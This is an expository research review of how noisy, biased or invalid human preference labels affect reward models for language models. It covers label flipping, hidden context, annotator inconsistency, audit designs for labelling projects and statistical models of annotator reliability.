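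This result is surprising because one would expect reversing the labels on clear pairs to do more harm than reversing those on close pairs. Reversing every label on a pair changes its log-odds from $d$ to $-d$, a shift of $2d$, which is 0.2 for a close pair with a gap of 0.1 and 6 for a clear pair with a gap of 3. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. This is partly right, since a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds little to the loss, but the same pair adds a great deal once its label is reversed. The result needs repeating on other datasets before anyone relies on it.

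It is also weaker evidence about uncertain annotators than it seems. People who can't decide between two similar responses often guess, and a guess agrees with the original label about half the time. Wu instead reversed every label in the chosen group, which made the labels on close pairs systematically wrong.

### Picking the best of 64

Wu also tested how well the reward models select responses. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Developers can use this method, called best-of-N sampling, to improve a model's answers without further training. Wu then scored the picks with a "gold" reward model trained on the original labels.

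The gold judge scored the uncorrupted reward model's picks 0.335 higher than random picks. This gain shrank as the error rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Every reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. This would happen with any scoring system, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of eight, even if the scores are random. A developer who tracks only the reward model's own scores therefore cannot tell whether the picks are improving.

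The gold judge was trained on the original labels from the same dataset. Wu estimates that 10–15% of those labels were already noise, and any systematic errors in them would affect the judge too. If HH-RLHF's annotators gave too much credit to length, so would the judge, and it would reward a model for making the same mistake. The experiment measures how far added errors move a reward model from the original labels, but not how far those labels are from what people want.

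A systematic error, such as favouring longer responses, would affect the picks differently. Suppose quality and length vary independently among 64 candidates, and the reward gives one point for each standard deviation of quality and 0.8 of a point for each standard deviation of length. The chosen response would be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with 2.3 if the reward measured quality alone. It would also be about 1.5 standard deviations longer. Because users would still get better answers than before, a developer might take the improvement as proof that the labels were sound.

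Liu, Shi and Sun describe the general problem. A reward model's score differs from a response's true value by some error, and because optimisation favours high scores, it tends to find responses whose scores are too high. It also produces responses unlike any that the annotators compared, and good accuracy on the original pairs guarantees little about accuracy on these. They describe averaging the scores of several reward models as one remedy. This should reduce mistakes peculiar to one model, but models trained on the same biased labels will all have the same length bonus.

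### Can training allow for wrong labels?

A developer who knows the rate of random errors can easily correct for it. If 65% of labels favour A and the error rate is 0.2, the true share is $(0.65 - 0.2)/0.6$, or 75%. Wrongly assuming a rate of 0.3 would give 87.5% and nearly double the estimated reward gap between A and B.

Error rates probably vary between pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate rate for each one. Their method modifies direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, but the same change works for reward models. The loss for label $i$ becomes

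$$-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the recorded choice, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the estimated probability that the label is wrong. The bracket is the formula for random errors with a separate error rate for each pair.

Suppose the reward model gives a recorded choice a probability of only 10%. The ordinary loss is 2.30, and the label has a large effect on the model. If the estimated chance that the label is wrong is 30%, the loss falls to 1.08 and the effect is less than an eighth as large. At 50% the label has no effect, and above 50% it trains the model to favour the response that the annotator rejected.

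A second model estimates the error rates from the lengths of the two responses, the predictability of their wording, and the gap between their scores. Long or confusing responses are presumably harder to judge, so annotators are likely to make more mistakes on them. The method alternates between training the two models.

Xu and colleagues prove that training on the corrupted labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones if the error rates are correct. They also prove that the estimated error rates converge quickly to the right values if the preference probabilities are already correct. Each proof therefore assumes the other's conclusion. The labels on a single pair can't separate the error rate from the preference probability. If 65% of the labels favour A, perhaps 65% of people prefer it and nobody made a mistake, or 75% prefer it and 20% of labels are wrong, or 90% prefer it and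 31% are wrong. The method can distinguish these cases only by assuming that errors depend on the chosen features in a particular way.

It also assumes that annotators first form a true preference, and that something like a distraction then corrupts the label. This fits a slip of the mouse, but not an annotator who had no preference or answered a different question. If 65% is how strongly people lean towards A, "correcting" it to 75% overstates their preference.

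The method can't represent a bias towards longer responses. It uses the size of the length difference but not which response is longer, so it assigns the same error rate whether the annotator chose the longer or the shorter one. Changing the features wouldn't be enough to fix this. When the longer response really is ahead by 0.5, the bonus raises its share from 62% to 79%, but reversing labels can only produce a share between 38% and 62%.

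On the errors it was designed for, the method works very well. Xu and colleagues reversed labels in UltraFeedback and measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly. With 40% of labels reversed, the results were:

| Language model | Standard training | Flipping-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 51.9% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 78.5% |

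The researchers used a logistic model to choose which labels to reverse, based on features of the kind the method uses. They made the test harder by giving the method only the length features, although the errors were still of the type it assumes. Without added errors, the method raised Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but another AI model judged the resulting answers no better than those from standard training. These results don't show how well the method would work on real annotators' mistakes.

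### When no label is wrong

A reward model can go wrong even if every annotator reports a real preference accurately. *Distributional Preference Learning* studies "hidden context", which is anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity, the question they answered or their mood that day. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, which count how many choices a response wins across all these influences, regardless of how much the response matters to the people who choose it.

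The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and give the benefit of each answer some invented values:

| Answer | Well-off users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average benefit |
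|---|---|---|---|
| Explains Pell Grants | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Covers something else | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The answer about grants does more good on average, but the other one wins 80% of the comparisons and gets a reward that is 1.39 higher. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income users, its average benefit would be 0.4 and the other answer would be better on average, but the labels would be the same. The paper proves more generally that no method that sees only comparisons, however many, can always recover the order of average benefit.

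Counting choices equally can be reasonable. The paper points out that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a developer who wants labels to work as votes may prefer equal weights. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting scores as a measure of how much good each response does.

Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it acts like random noise. The paper proves that if the hidden influences on each response are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution, the fitted reward model ranks responses by their average benefit. This condition fails when only some annotators prefer longer responses, because their preference affects long and short responses differently.

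HH-RLHF contains hidden context of its own. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one part of the dataset and the more harmless response in the other, but a reward model trained on both parts doesn't know which question each annotator answered. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
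|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in a quarter of cases, although the harmlessness labels alone would have prevented nearly all of these failures. Each set of labels may be valid for its own question, but fitting one score to both causes the problem.

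The researchers address this with a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version trained on the combined labels, the response itself explained 53% of the variation in predicted scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. The lower figure for the combined labels was a correct sign that something was missing. In another version, ranking each response by a score near the bottom of its range cut the failures on jailbreaks to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. A wide range shows that people's choices conflict, but not whether they have different values, understand the question differently or are guessing.

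### A 13-point difference in harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs that invalid answers shift a dataset in one direction. They used the harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each judged the same 150 prompts. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on the scale, and a question about how to traffic children marked 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they then calculated an inconsistency ratio:

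$$\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of their ratings picked at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The half of the annotators with the higher ratios rated harm 13.2 points lower on average than the other half. Across all annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more permissive, rather than adding symmetric noise. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

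That percentage is hard to match with the details in their appendix. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Only the two counts combined, 28 prompts or 18.7%, come close to the reported figure. Removing half the annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so even the 17 changes can't all be due to inconsistency.

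The 13-point difference also matters less for pairwise labels than for ratings. A constant shift would affect a filter that blocks anything rated above 50, but it doesn't change which of two responses is rated higher. The less consistent annotators would distort a reward model only if they were more lenient towards some responses than others. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators would improve one.

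### Is there less room at the top of the scale?

The correlation could instead be an effect of the rating scale. Strict annotators might look consistent only because they rate most prompts near 100, which leaves their ratings little room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings that average 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50, but the maximum falls to 40 for an average of 80 and 30 for an average of 90.

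The inconsistency ratio removes part of this effect. If all of a person's ratings are squeezed into half the range, the variance within themes and the variance of random sets both fall to a quarter, so the ratio stays the same. But the upper limit of the scale squeezes ratings unevenly, because it affects only the most harmful prompts.

An invented example shows what can happen. Four annotators rate five prompts in a mild theme and five in a serious one, and none of them would ever change a rating if asked again. The second and third agree with the first about how the prompts compare, but are stricter by 30 and 50 points, up to the limit of 100. The fourth gives every prompt in a theme the same rating:

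| Annotator | Mild theme | Serious theme | Average rating | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 45 | 0.27 |
| 30 points stricter | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 72 | 0.24 |
| 50 points stricter | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 100 for all five | 85 | 0.35 |
| Rates by theme | 60 for all five | 95 for all five | 77.5 | 0 |

Being 30 points stricter lowers the ratio slightly, as the rival explanation predicts, but being 50 points stricter raises it. The limit shrinks differences both between and within themes, so it can raise or lower the ratio. It could still have contributed to the real result, because annotators' ratios varied little (standard deviation about 0.09).

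If the rival explanation is right, very lenient annotators should also look consistent, because the bottom of the scale limits ratings just as the top does. The highest ratios should belong to annotators who are neither very strict nor very lenient. The existing data could test both predictions. If the correlation remained strong among prompts that nearly everyone rated between 30 and 70, the ends of the scale could not be the main cause.

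The fourth annotator points to a more serious problem. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts of varying harmfulness. In their example of generating prompts about guns, the mildest ask about background checks and the worst ask how to buy and sell weapons illegally. Someone who rates these very differently is paying attention, but gets a higher ratio than someone who rates anything about guns at 95. If strict people tend to judge by topic and lenient people tend to judge case by case, the ratio would fall as harm ratings rose, even if everyone had firm opinions and the scale had no upper limit. Developers who remove annotators with high ratios for being inconsistent could therefore lose the people who distinguish most carefully between prompts.

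## How can labels be tested before they are combined?

Ghafouri and colleagues needed their inconsistency ratio because nobody in PluriHarms judged the same prompt twice. A developer still planning a project can include repeat judgements, along with other checks that existing datasets rarely allow.

Suppose a company wants labels on 10,000 pairs of responses to people seeking everyday advice. It hires 50 annotators, gives each a separate set of 200 pairs, and asks which response in each pair is more helpful. Under the guidelines, a helpful response leaves the user able to act. Annotators must choose one response or report a fault in the pair. The software randomly places one response on the left of the screen and the other on the right, and records their positions.

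### Six tests

An audit of this project could add 2,200 judgements and 15 interviews:

| Test | Size | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair again after two weeks | 400 pairs | Guesses and passing moods | A misreading that the annotator applies every time |
| Same pair with the sides swapped | 400 pairs | Choices that depend on position | Any bias tied to the text, such as a liking for length |
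| Same pair with the question reworded | 400 pairs | Choices that depend on particular words | A misreading that both wordings allow |
| Two identical responses | 200 pairs | People who don't read, and habits of clicking one side | Careful readers who have no preference or misread the question |
| Separate scores for each response | 200 pairs, scored twice | Preferences that appear in only one format | Faults common to both formats |
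| Interviews about the question | 15 people | Different readings of "helpful" | Rare readings, and influences that people can't report |

An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting could pass the first five tests. Only the interview is likely to expose the misreading.

Each annotator sees the exact repeats, the swapped pairs and the reworded pairs two weeks after the originals, so the exact repeats provide a baseline. If annotators repeat 70% of their choices when nothing changes and 69% when the question is reworded, the rewording has had little visible effect.

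A reworded question must keep the meaning of the original. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a rewording of "Is this response helpful?" They reject adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy, because that introduces a second criterion. They also accept replacing "harmful" with "dangerous", which is doubtful, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

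The company should also compare which responses people chose under each wording. A new wording might make everyone slightly more likely to pick the longer response. That would barely change how often people make the same choice twice, but it could bias a reward model.

Another approach is to give different wordings to different people, so that annotators don't judge a pair they remember. Kern and colleagues did this in their hate-speech experiment, with 917 annotators and five screen layouts. The majority hate-speech labels from any two layouts agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But only three people labelled each tweet in each layout, so some of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of layout. A company copying this design should give the original version to two separate groups, to measure how much labels differ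 when the version is the same.

### Swapping the sides

Swapped pairs are a surprisingly weak test for position bias. Let $p_L$ be the chance that an annotator chooses response A when it is on the left, and $p_R$ the chance when it is on the right. If A is equally likely to start on either side, swapping the sides lowers the expected agreement by

$$(p_L - p_R)^2$$

In the earlier example, the mild tendency to choose the left response made these chances 83% and 65%. Agreement would fall from 63% to 60%. With 400 pairs in each test, a difference of up to about 7 points could easily arise by chance.

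The company could detect the same tendency in the 10,000 ordinary labels at no extra cost. If every pair had that score gap, annotators would choose the left response 59% of the time instead of 50%, and the margin of error would be only one point. Some annotators may favour the left and others the right, so the company should also check each person's 200 labels. It can still use the swapped pairs to estimate how many labels the tendency changes.

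### How many repeats are enough?

If annotators repeat a share $a$ of $n$ choices, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68% agreement on 75 pairs, which gives a margin of error of 10.6 points. With 400 pairs, the margin would be 4.6 points.

The formula assumes that every repeat is independent, but one careless person can fail many of them. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the margin by $\sqrt{1 + (k-1)r}$, where $k$ is the number of repeats per person and $r$ is the correlation between one person's results. With an invented correlation of 0.1, the margins become:

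| Repeats | People | Margin if independent | Margin with $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 10 | 10.6 points | 13.6 points |
| 400 | 50 | 4.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 10 | 4.6 points | 10.1 points |

It is therefore better to collect a few repeats from everyone than many from a few people.

Judging individual annotators takes far more repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per person, but 20 is too few to decide whom to exclude. If the company dropped anyone who repeated fewer than 12 of 20 choices, a quarter of the annotators who choose by coin toss would pass. The company would also wrongly drop about 16% of those who repeat 68% of their choices in the long run.

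### Remembering the first answer

Someone who remembers an earlier choice may simply repeat it. If annotators copy a share $m$ of their second choices from memory, and the rest agree at a rate $a$, the observed agreement is

$$m + (1-m)a$$

Annotators who guessed every time but copied 36% of their earlier guesses would reach 68%, the same rate as the retest.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items between a pair and its repeat, to prevent direct recall. Survey research suggests this may not be enough. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. Sixty percent could, and the researchers estimated that 17% of those people did it from memory, while the others had a stable opinion or guessed correctly. A one-minute grammar task, meant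 to disrupt memory, made no difference.

A longer delay between asking and re-asking a question makes people less likely to remember their first answer. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite earlier research in which about 70% of people reproduced an answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. In their own study of a German survey panel, some members still remembered their answers after four months, but most didn't, and the researchers consider the risk of memory effects low after that long.

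These studies asked people to recall an answer, not to judge the question again, so they don't give a value of $m$ for pairwise labels. Annotators who have read hundreds of similar pairs in the meantime may forget more. Two weeks is a compromise, because after four months many contractors will have left and those who remain may really have changed their minds.

The company could also ask annotators whether they remember each repeated pair. If annotators agree with themselves more often on the pairs they remember, memory may be inflating their measured consistency. But several studies found that people remember extreme answers better. Strong preferences may be both easier to remember and more stable, which would produce the same difference even if annotators weren't repeating remembered answers.

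### What do attention checks catch?

In the imagined project, an attentive annotator should report a pair of identical responses as faulty. Anyone who chooses one instead probably didn't read both. Their choices are still informative, because a preference for one side is easy to see when the content is identical.

Passing such a check doesn't make someone's other labels valid. Qiu and colleagues planted identical pairs in their study of how similar people find two responses. Annotators gave these pairs the highest possible similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements, but their agreement about similarity of meaning on ordinary pairs was low (an alpha of 0.33). They were evidently reading the texts but judging them differently.

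Health researchers use a related check in discrete choice experiments, which ask people to choose between options such as two treatments. They include a question in which one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults* excluded the 19.8% of its sample who chose the worse of two walking programmes in a single such question, leaving 802 people.

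Someone who guesses has an even chance of passing a check with two options. If all of the roughly 198 people who failed were guessing, about as many guessers probably passed and stayed in the sample. Four such checks would let through only one guesser in 16. The identical pairs avoid this problem because an annotator has to click a separate button to pass.

### Comparing two formats

People use rating scales in very different ways. When Zhao and colleagues had experts score paintings from 1 to 5, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. The company should therefore check only which response the same annotator scored higher. A scale from 0 to 100 would keep ties rare.

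The scores also need their own baseline, which is why annotators score each of the 200 pairs twice. Suppose, with invented results, that they repeat 70% of their choices, and that their scores favour the same response both times in 66% of pairs. If the two formats reveal the same preferences apart from random error, a choice should match a score at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(2 \times 0.70 - 1)(2 \times 0.66 - 1)} = 0.68$$

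This adapts the correction for attenuation to choices. A match rate of 66% would give the company no reason to worry about format. At 55%, the two formats would probably be bringing out different preferences. The company would then have to decide which format better suits its purpose, because the audit can't show which one is right.

### Asking annotators what the question means

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgements. Survey researchers call these cognitive interviews. The interviewer might ask an annotator to restate the question in their own words and then think aloud while comparing two replies.

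*Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* describes a pilot in which participants explained key terms in their own words. Some misunderstood the rates describing a test's accuracy, so the researchers added training on these rates and a quiz to check that the training had worked.

The interviewer should ask the annotator what "helpful" means before they compare any replies. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they never made, so an annotator's explanation afterwards may not describe how they chose.

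Fifteen interviews will usually reveal a common reading but may miss a rare one. If one annotator in ten reads the question in a particular way, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 15 interviewees does ($0.9^{15} = 0.21$). The company can then write pairs where the readings it found favour different replies, such as a warm reply against a practical one, and show them to all 50 annotators.

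### Splitting the variance

The tests so far treat each source of inconsistency separately. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates the size of several sources together. Older test theory divides a score into a true score and a single error term. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that generalizability theory replaces that term with a separate one for each feature of the measurement that could have been different.

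Suppose annotators rate how much better response A is than response B, from −3 to 3, and the company assigns the letters at random. The variance of the ratings might divide like this:

| Source | What it means | Invented variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pair (the item) | Differences between pairs in the average judgement | 30 |
| Pair and person | Lasting differences between people about particular pairs | 20 |
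| Pair and wording | Shifts in everyone's judgement of a pair when the question changes | 10 |
| Pair and occasion | Shifts in everyone's judgement of a pair from one day to another | 2 |
| Remainder | Everything else, including one person's changes of mind and slips | 38 |

If the company wants the average judgement of each pair, only the 30 in the top row is signal. Averaging reduces the other terms, but each one shrinks only when the company varies its source. With $n_p$ people, $n_w$ wordings, $n_o$ occasions and $N$ judgements per pair, the share of variance that is signal is

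$$G = \frac{30}{30 + 20/n_p + 10/n_w + 2/n_o + 38/N}$$

| Judgements of each pair | $G$ |
|---|---|
| One person, once | 0.30 |
| One person on 20 days | 0.48 |
| 20 people on one day, all with the same wording | 0.67 |
| 20 people on one day, five with each of four wordings | 0.80 |

The last three designs use the same number of judgements. Asking one person repeatedly helps least, because that person's tastes and the wording affect every answer in the same way. These repeated effects would also make a repeat test overstate reliability. One person's ratings on two days would correlate at 0.60, although only half of that correlation comes from a judgement that people share.

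The table has no separate row for misreadings. If only some annotators misread the question, the effect falls under "pair and person", where it looks like a difference in taste. If everyone misreads it the same way, the effect counts as signal.

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) applied the theory to their own test of AI systems. Three Bangla-speaking annotators rated how well the emojis chosen by eight systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. In a conventional analysis, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly. None did when the researchers treated the three annotators as a sample from a wider population. Dropping one annotator changed the winner in two cases out of three.

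They calculate that a reliable ranking ($G$ of at least 0.8) would need 27 annotators, and that with only three annotators, no number of extra sentences would be enough. The second conclusion is sound, but 27 is probably too low. The systems' average scores differed less than we would expect from annotator disagreement alone, so the usual estimate of the real variance between systems is negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting a negative estimate to zero, and then no number of annotators would be enough.

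The imagined audit would need extra data for this analysis, because its annotators mostly judge different pairs. Ten annotators could rate the same 20 pairs under two wordings on two occasions, which adds 800 judgements. With only two wordings, the estimate of the wording's effect would be very rough. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of preferences in AI models, simulated datasets the same size as its own but with no instrument effect, to see how large an effect its method would report anyway. The company can use the same check to see how rough its estimate is.

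### Can a single label be classified?

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different response to each of their four kinds of label:

| Kind of response | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Improve how the task elicits preferences, and interpret the label with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Fix the instrument or screen the annotators |
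| Genuine preference | Train on it, using methods that preserve real differences between people |

These responses make sense if the developer knows which kind of label it has. A single label can't show this, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, and asking the annotator once more doesn't help much. Suppose 40% of labels are guesses, and the rest come from people who choose their preferred response 90% of the time. If an annotator changes their answer, the chance that they were guessing rises from 40% to 65%. If they repeat it, the chance falls to 29%. Deleting every label that changed would remove 31% of the data, and more than a third of the deleted labels would come from people with a real preference.

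Health researchers have no consensus on what to do with people who fail such tests, according to *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a guide to choice experiments. The guide notes that changing an answer is compatible with the standard theory of choice. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 77% of 161 people gave the same answer to a repeated question. The researchers kept everyone, partly because excluding people could have removed valid preferences.

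Classifying types of item is more realistic. Suppose the 400 exact repeats include 100 pairs of replies to small talk, and annotators repeat 52% of those choices but 76% of the others. Guessing or very mild preferences could produce the 52%. In either case, the company could leave small talk out of the next batch, or follow Ghafouri and colleagues' suggestion of asking only whether such a reply is acceptable. If the interviews show that a third of annotators read "helpful" as "kind", the company should rewrite the question and collect new labels for the affected pairs.

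Classifying annotators is harder, because each one repeats so few comparisons. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should behave around people, has every participant repeat the same 20 scenarios and weights each person's answers by their consistency. Using the same scenarios for everyone makes the comparison fairer. But if a company weighted pairwise labels this way, someone who chose by tossing a coin would agree with themselves half the time and get half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. A weight of $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the person's rate of agreement with themselves, would give the coin-tosser zero on average. It would also give little weight to people with real but mild preferences, and almost none to those who were close to indifferent.

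### What data does an audit need?

Anyone auditing a finished dataset needs to know who gave each label, when they gave it, which side each response was on, and exactly what the question said. The dataset must also include some pairs that the same person judged more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeats, varied wordings or dates needed for such an audit. They used PRISM and PluriHarms because both datasets include ratings of similar prompts by the same person.

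Other public datasets can be partly audited. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had several people judge each pair and published the guidelines, so outsiders can study disagreement between people who had the same instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 annotators from five countries, who made a median of 67 comparisons each. The instructions told them to rely solely on their own opinions, so the labels are meant to measure personal preference. The dataset is well suited to comparing groups of annotators.

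Researchers can also practise these tests on data that isn't about preferences. Kern and colleagues released their labels from all five screen layouts. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about attempts to influence teenagers, includes 749 records in which the same annotator labelled a text at the beginning and end of the project, with a code identifying each annotator. A developer publishing preference labels could release a similar file of repeated judgements, with the side, wording and date of each.

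## Should validity checks come before aggregation?

The audit of 10,000 pairs would add more than a fifth to the company's labelling and delay training by at least two weeks. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should do this kind of work because measurement validity is "logically prior" to aggregation. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers aggregate labels to find out what people prefer.
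2. Aggregation can only reveal preferences that the labels contain.
3. Some labels contain no preference, or a preference about something other than the question, especially when the question concerns values.
4. An aggregation rule can't tell these labels from the rest, and each kind needs a different remedy.
5. So developers must ask whether labels are valid before they ask how to combine them.

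Few people would deny that aggregation can only reveal what the labels contain, but how many labels contain no preference is an empirical question. In their conference abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues say only that the usual assumption "warrants systematic examination", but they open the full paper by saying that labels often don't reflect genuine preferences. PRISM and PluriHarms can't show how common such labels are, so the abstract's milder wording is better supported.

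### Three meanings of "before"

The argument establishes only that aggregation presupposes validity, so a combined score is worth little if the labels are invalid. The conclusion could also mean that developers must run validity checks first, or that they must fund those checks ahead of better aggregation methods, but the argument doesn't establish either claim.

A developer can fit a reward model before checking the labels, provided nobody relies on the model until the check is done. Pollsters work in the same order. An election forecast assumes that people told the pollster the truth, but pollsters add up the answers first and compare the total with the result afterwards.

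Some checks need aggregated labels. Balepur and colleagues took a majority vote on each pair of plans before testing whether people preferred the more helpful one. But developers have to save the individual labels before aggregating them. If they keep only the majority vote, nobody can later find out who changed their answers or who favoured the left side of the screen.

How much to spend on validity checks is a separate question, because little money should go to testing a presupposition that almost certainly holds. Checking whether annotators really prefer the right name for the South African president would be a waste, but the same check might be the best use of the budget when the labels compare advice about a family quarrel.

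Ghafouri and colleagues use all three meanings. When they call validity "logically prior", they mean that aggregation presupposes it. They also write that validity work should "precede or accompany" work on aggregation, so they don't require a strict order. Finally, they complain that the field has its priorities inverted, which is a claim about effort and money. It needs evidence that validity checks would improve models more than the alternatives would.

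### Can a model estimate reliability and preference together?

Since 1979, statisticians have had the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates the right answers and each person's reliability from the same data. It is an obvious objection to the claim that aggregation can't tell good labels from bad ones.

The method starts by treating the majority choice on each pair as the right answer. It then counts how often each annotator gave that answer, and uses these rates to work out the answers again, with more weight on reliable people. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle. In a simple version with two options, the estimate for one pair is a weighted vote:

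$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A is right})}{P(\text{B is right})} = \sum_j v_j \ln\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if annotator $j$ chose A and −1 if they chose B, and $q_j$ is the share of pairs that annotator $j$ gets right. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two who are right 60% of the time choose B. The odds in favour of A are $9 \times (2/3)^2 = 4$, so A is probably the right answer despite losing the vote.

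*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a fuller version to preference labels. This version allows a tie to be the right answer and estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can detect when an annotator declares too many ties.

A similar extension exists for the Bradley–Terry model. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, researchers give each annotator a reliability parameter $\beta_j$:

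$$P_j(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big)$$

An annotator with $\beta_j = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative value tends to choose the worse response. With a score gap of 1.1, someone with $\beta_j = 1$ picks the better response 75% of the time, and someone with $\beta_j = 0.5$ picks it 63% of the time. The second person might be careless or might have milder preferences, and $\beta_j$ is the same in both cases.

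Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could absorb much of the inconsistency they found, but argue that the extra parameters represent all failures as noise that differs only in amount, when a guess, a misread question and a preference that depends on wording need different treatment. That is a fair point about what developers should do next, but a model that identifies guessers and gives their labels less weight is still useful. Errors that annotators share are a more serious problem.

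### A bias that everyone shares

These methods estimate each annotator's reliability from how often annotators agree with one another, and they normally assume that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose eight of ten annotators always choose the longer response, two always choose the more useful one, and the longer response is the more useful one in half the pairs. The majority always chooses the longer response, so the eight appear to be right every time. The other two match the majority only half the time, which gives them a weight of $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, so the method ignores their labels even though they were the only annotators judging usefulness.

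A model with an explicit term for bias can't solve this from the labels alone either. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give annotator $k$ a parameter $\theta_k$ for how much they favour some declared attribute, such as length:

$$P_k(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B) + \theta_k z\big)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if only A has the attribute, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. Now suppose one annotator chooses the longer response 50% of the time and another chooses it 65% of the time, which are leads of 0 and 0.6 in log-odds. At least two explanations fit:

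| Explanation | True lead of the longer response | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour length | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| No bias on average | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

In each row, the true lead plus the annotator's bias is 0 for the first annotator and 0.6 for the second. We can tell from the labels that the second annotator favours length by 0.6 more than the first. But we can't tell whether the longer response is better or worse, and more labels from the same people wouldn't help. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, if annotators judged enough of the same pairs, their labels determine the differences between their biases but not the average bias.

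Other models have similar gaps. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes one in which reversing the sign of every response's score and every annotator's $\beta_j$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to assume that most annotators aren't choosing the worse response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator, which requires rankings of at least three responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise labels can't separate a response's average reward from its variance. To separate them, it adds information about how likely each response is to exceed two fixed standards.

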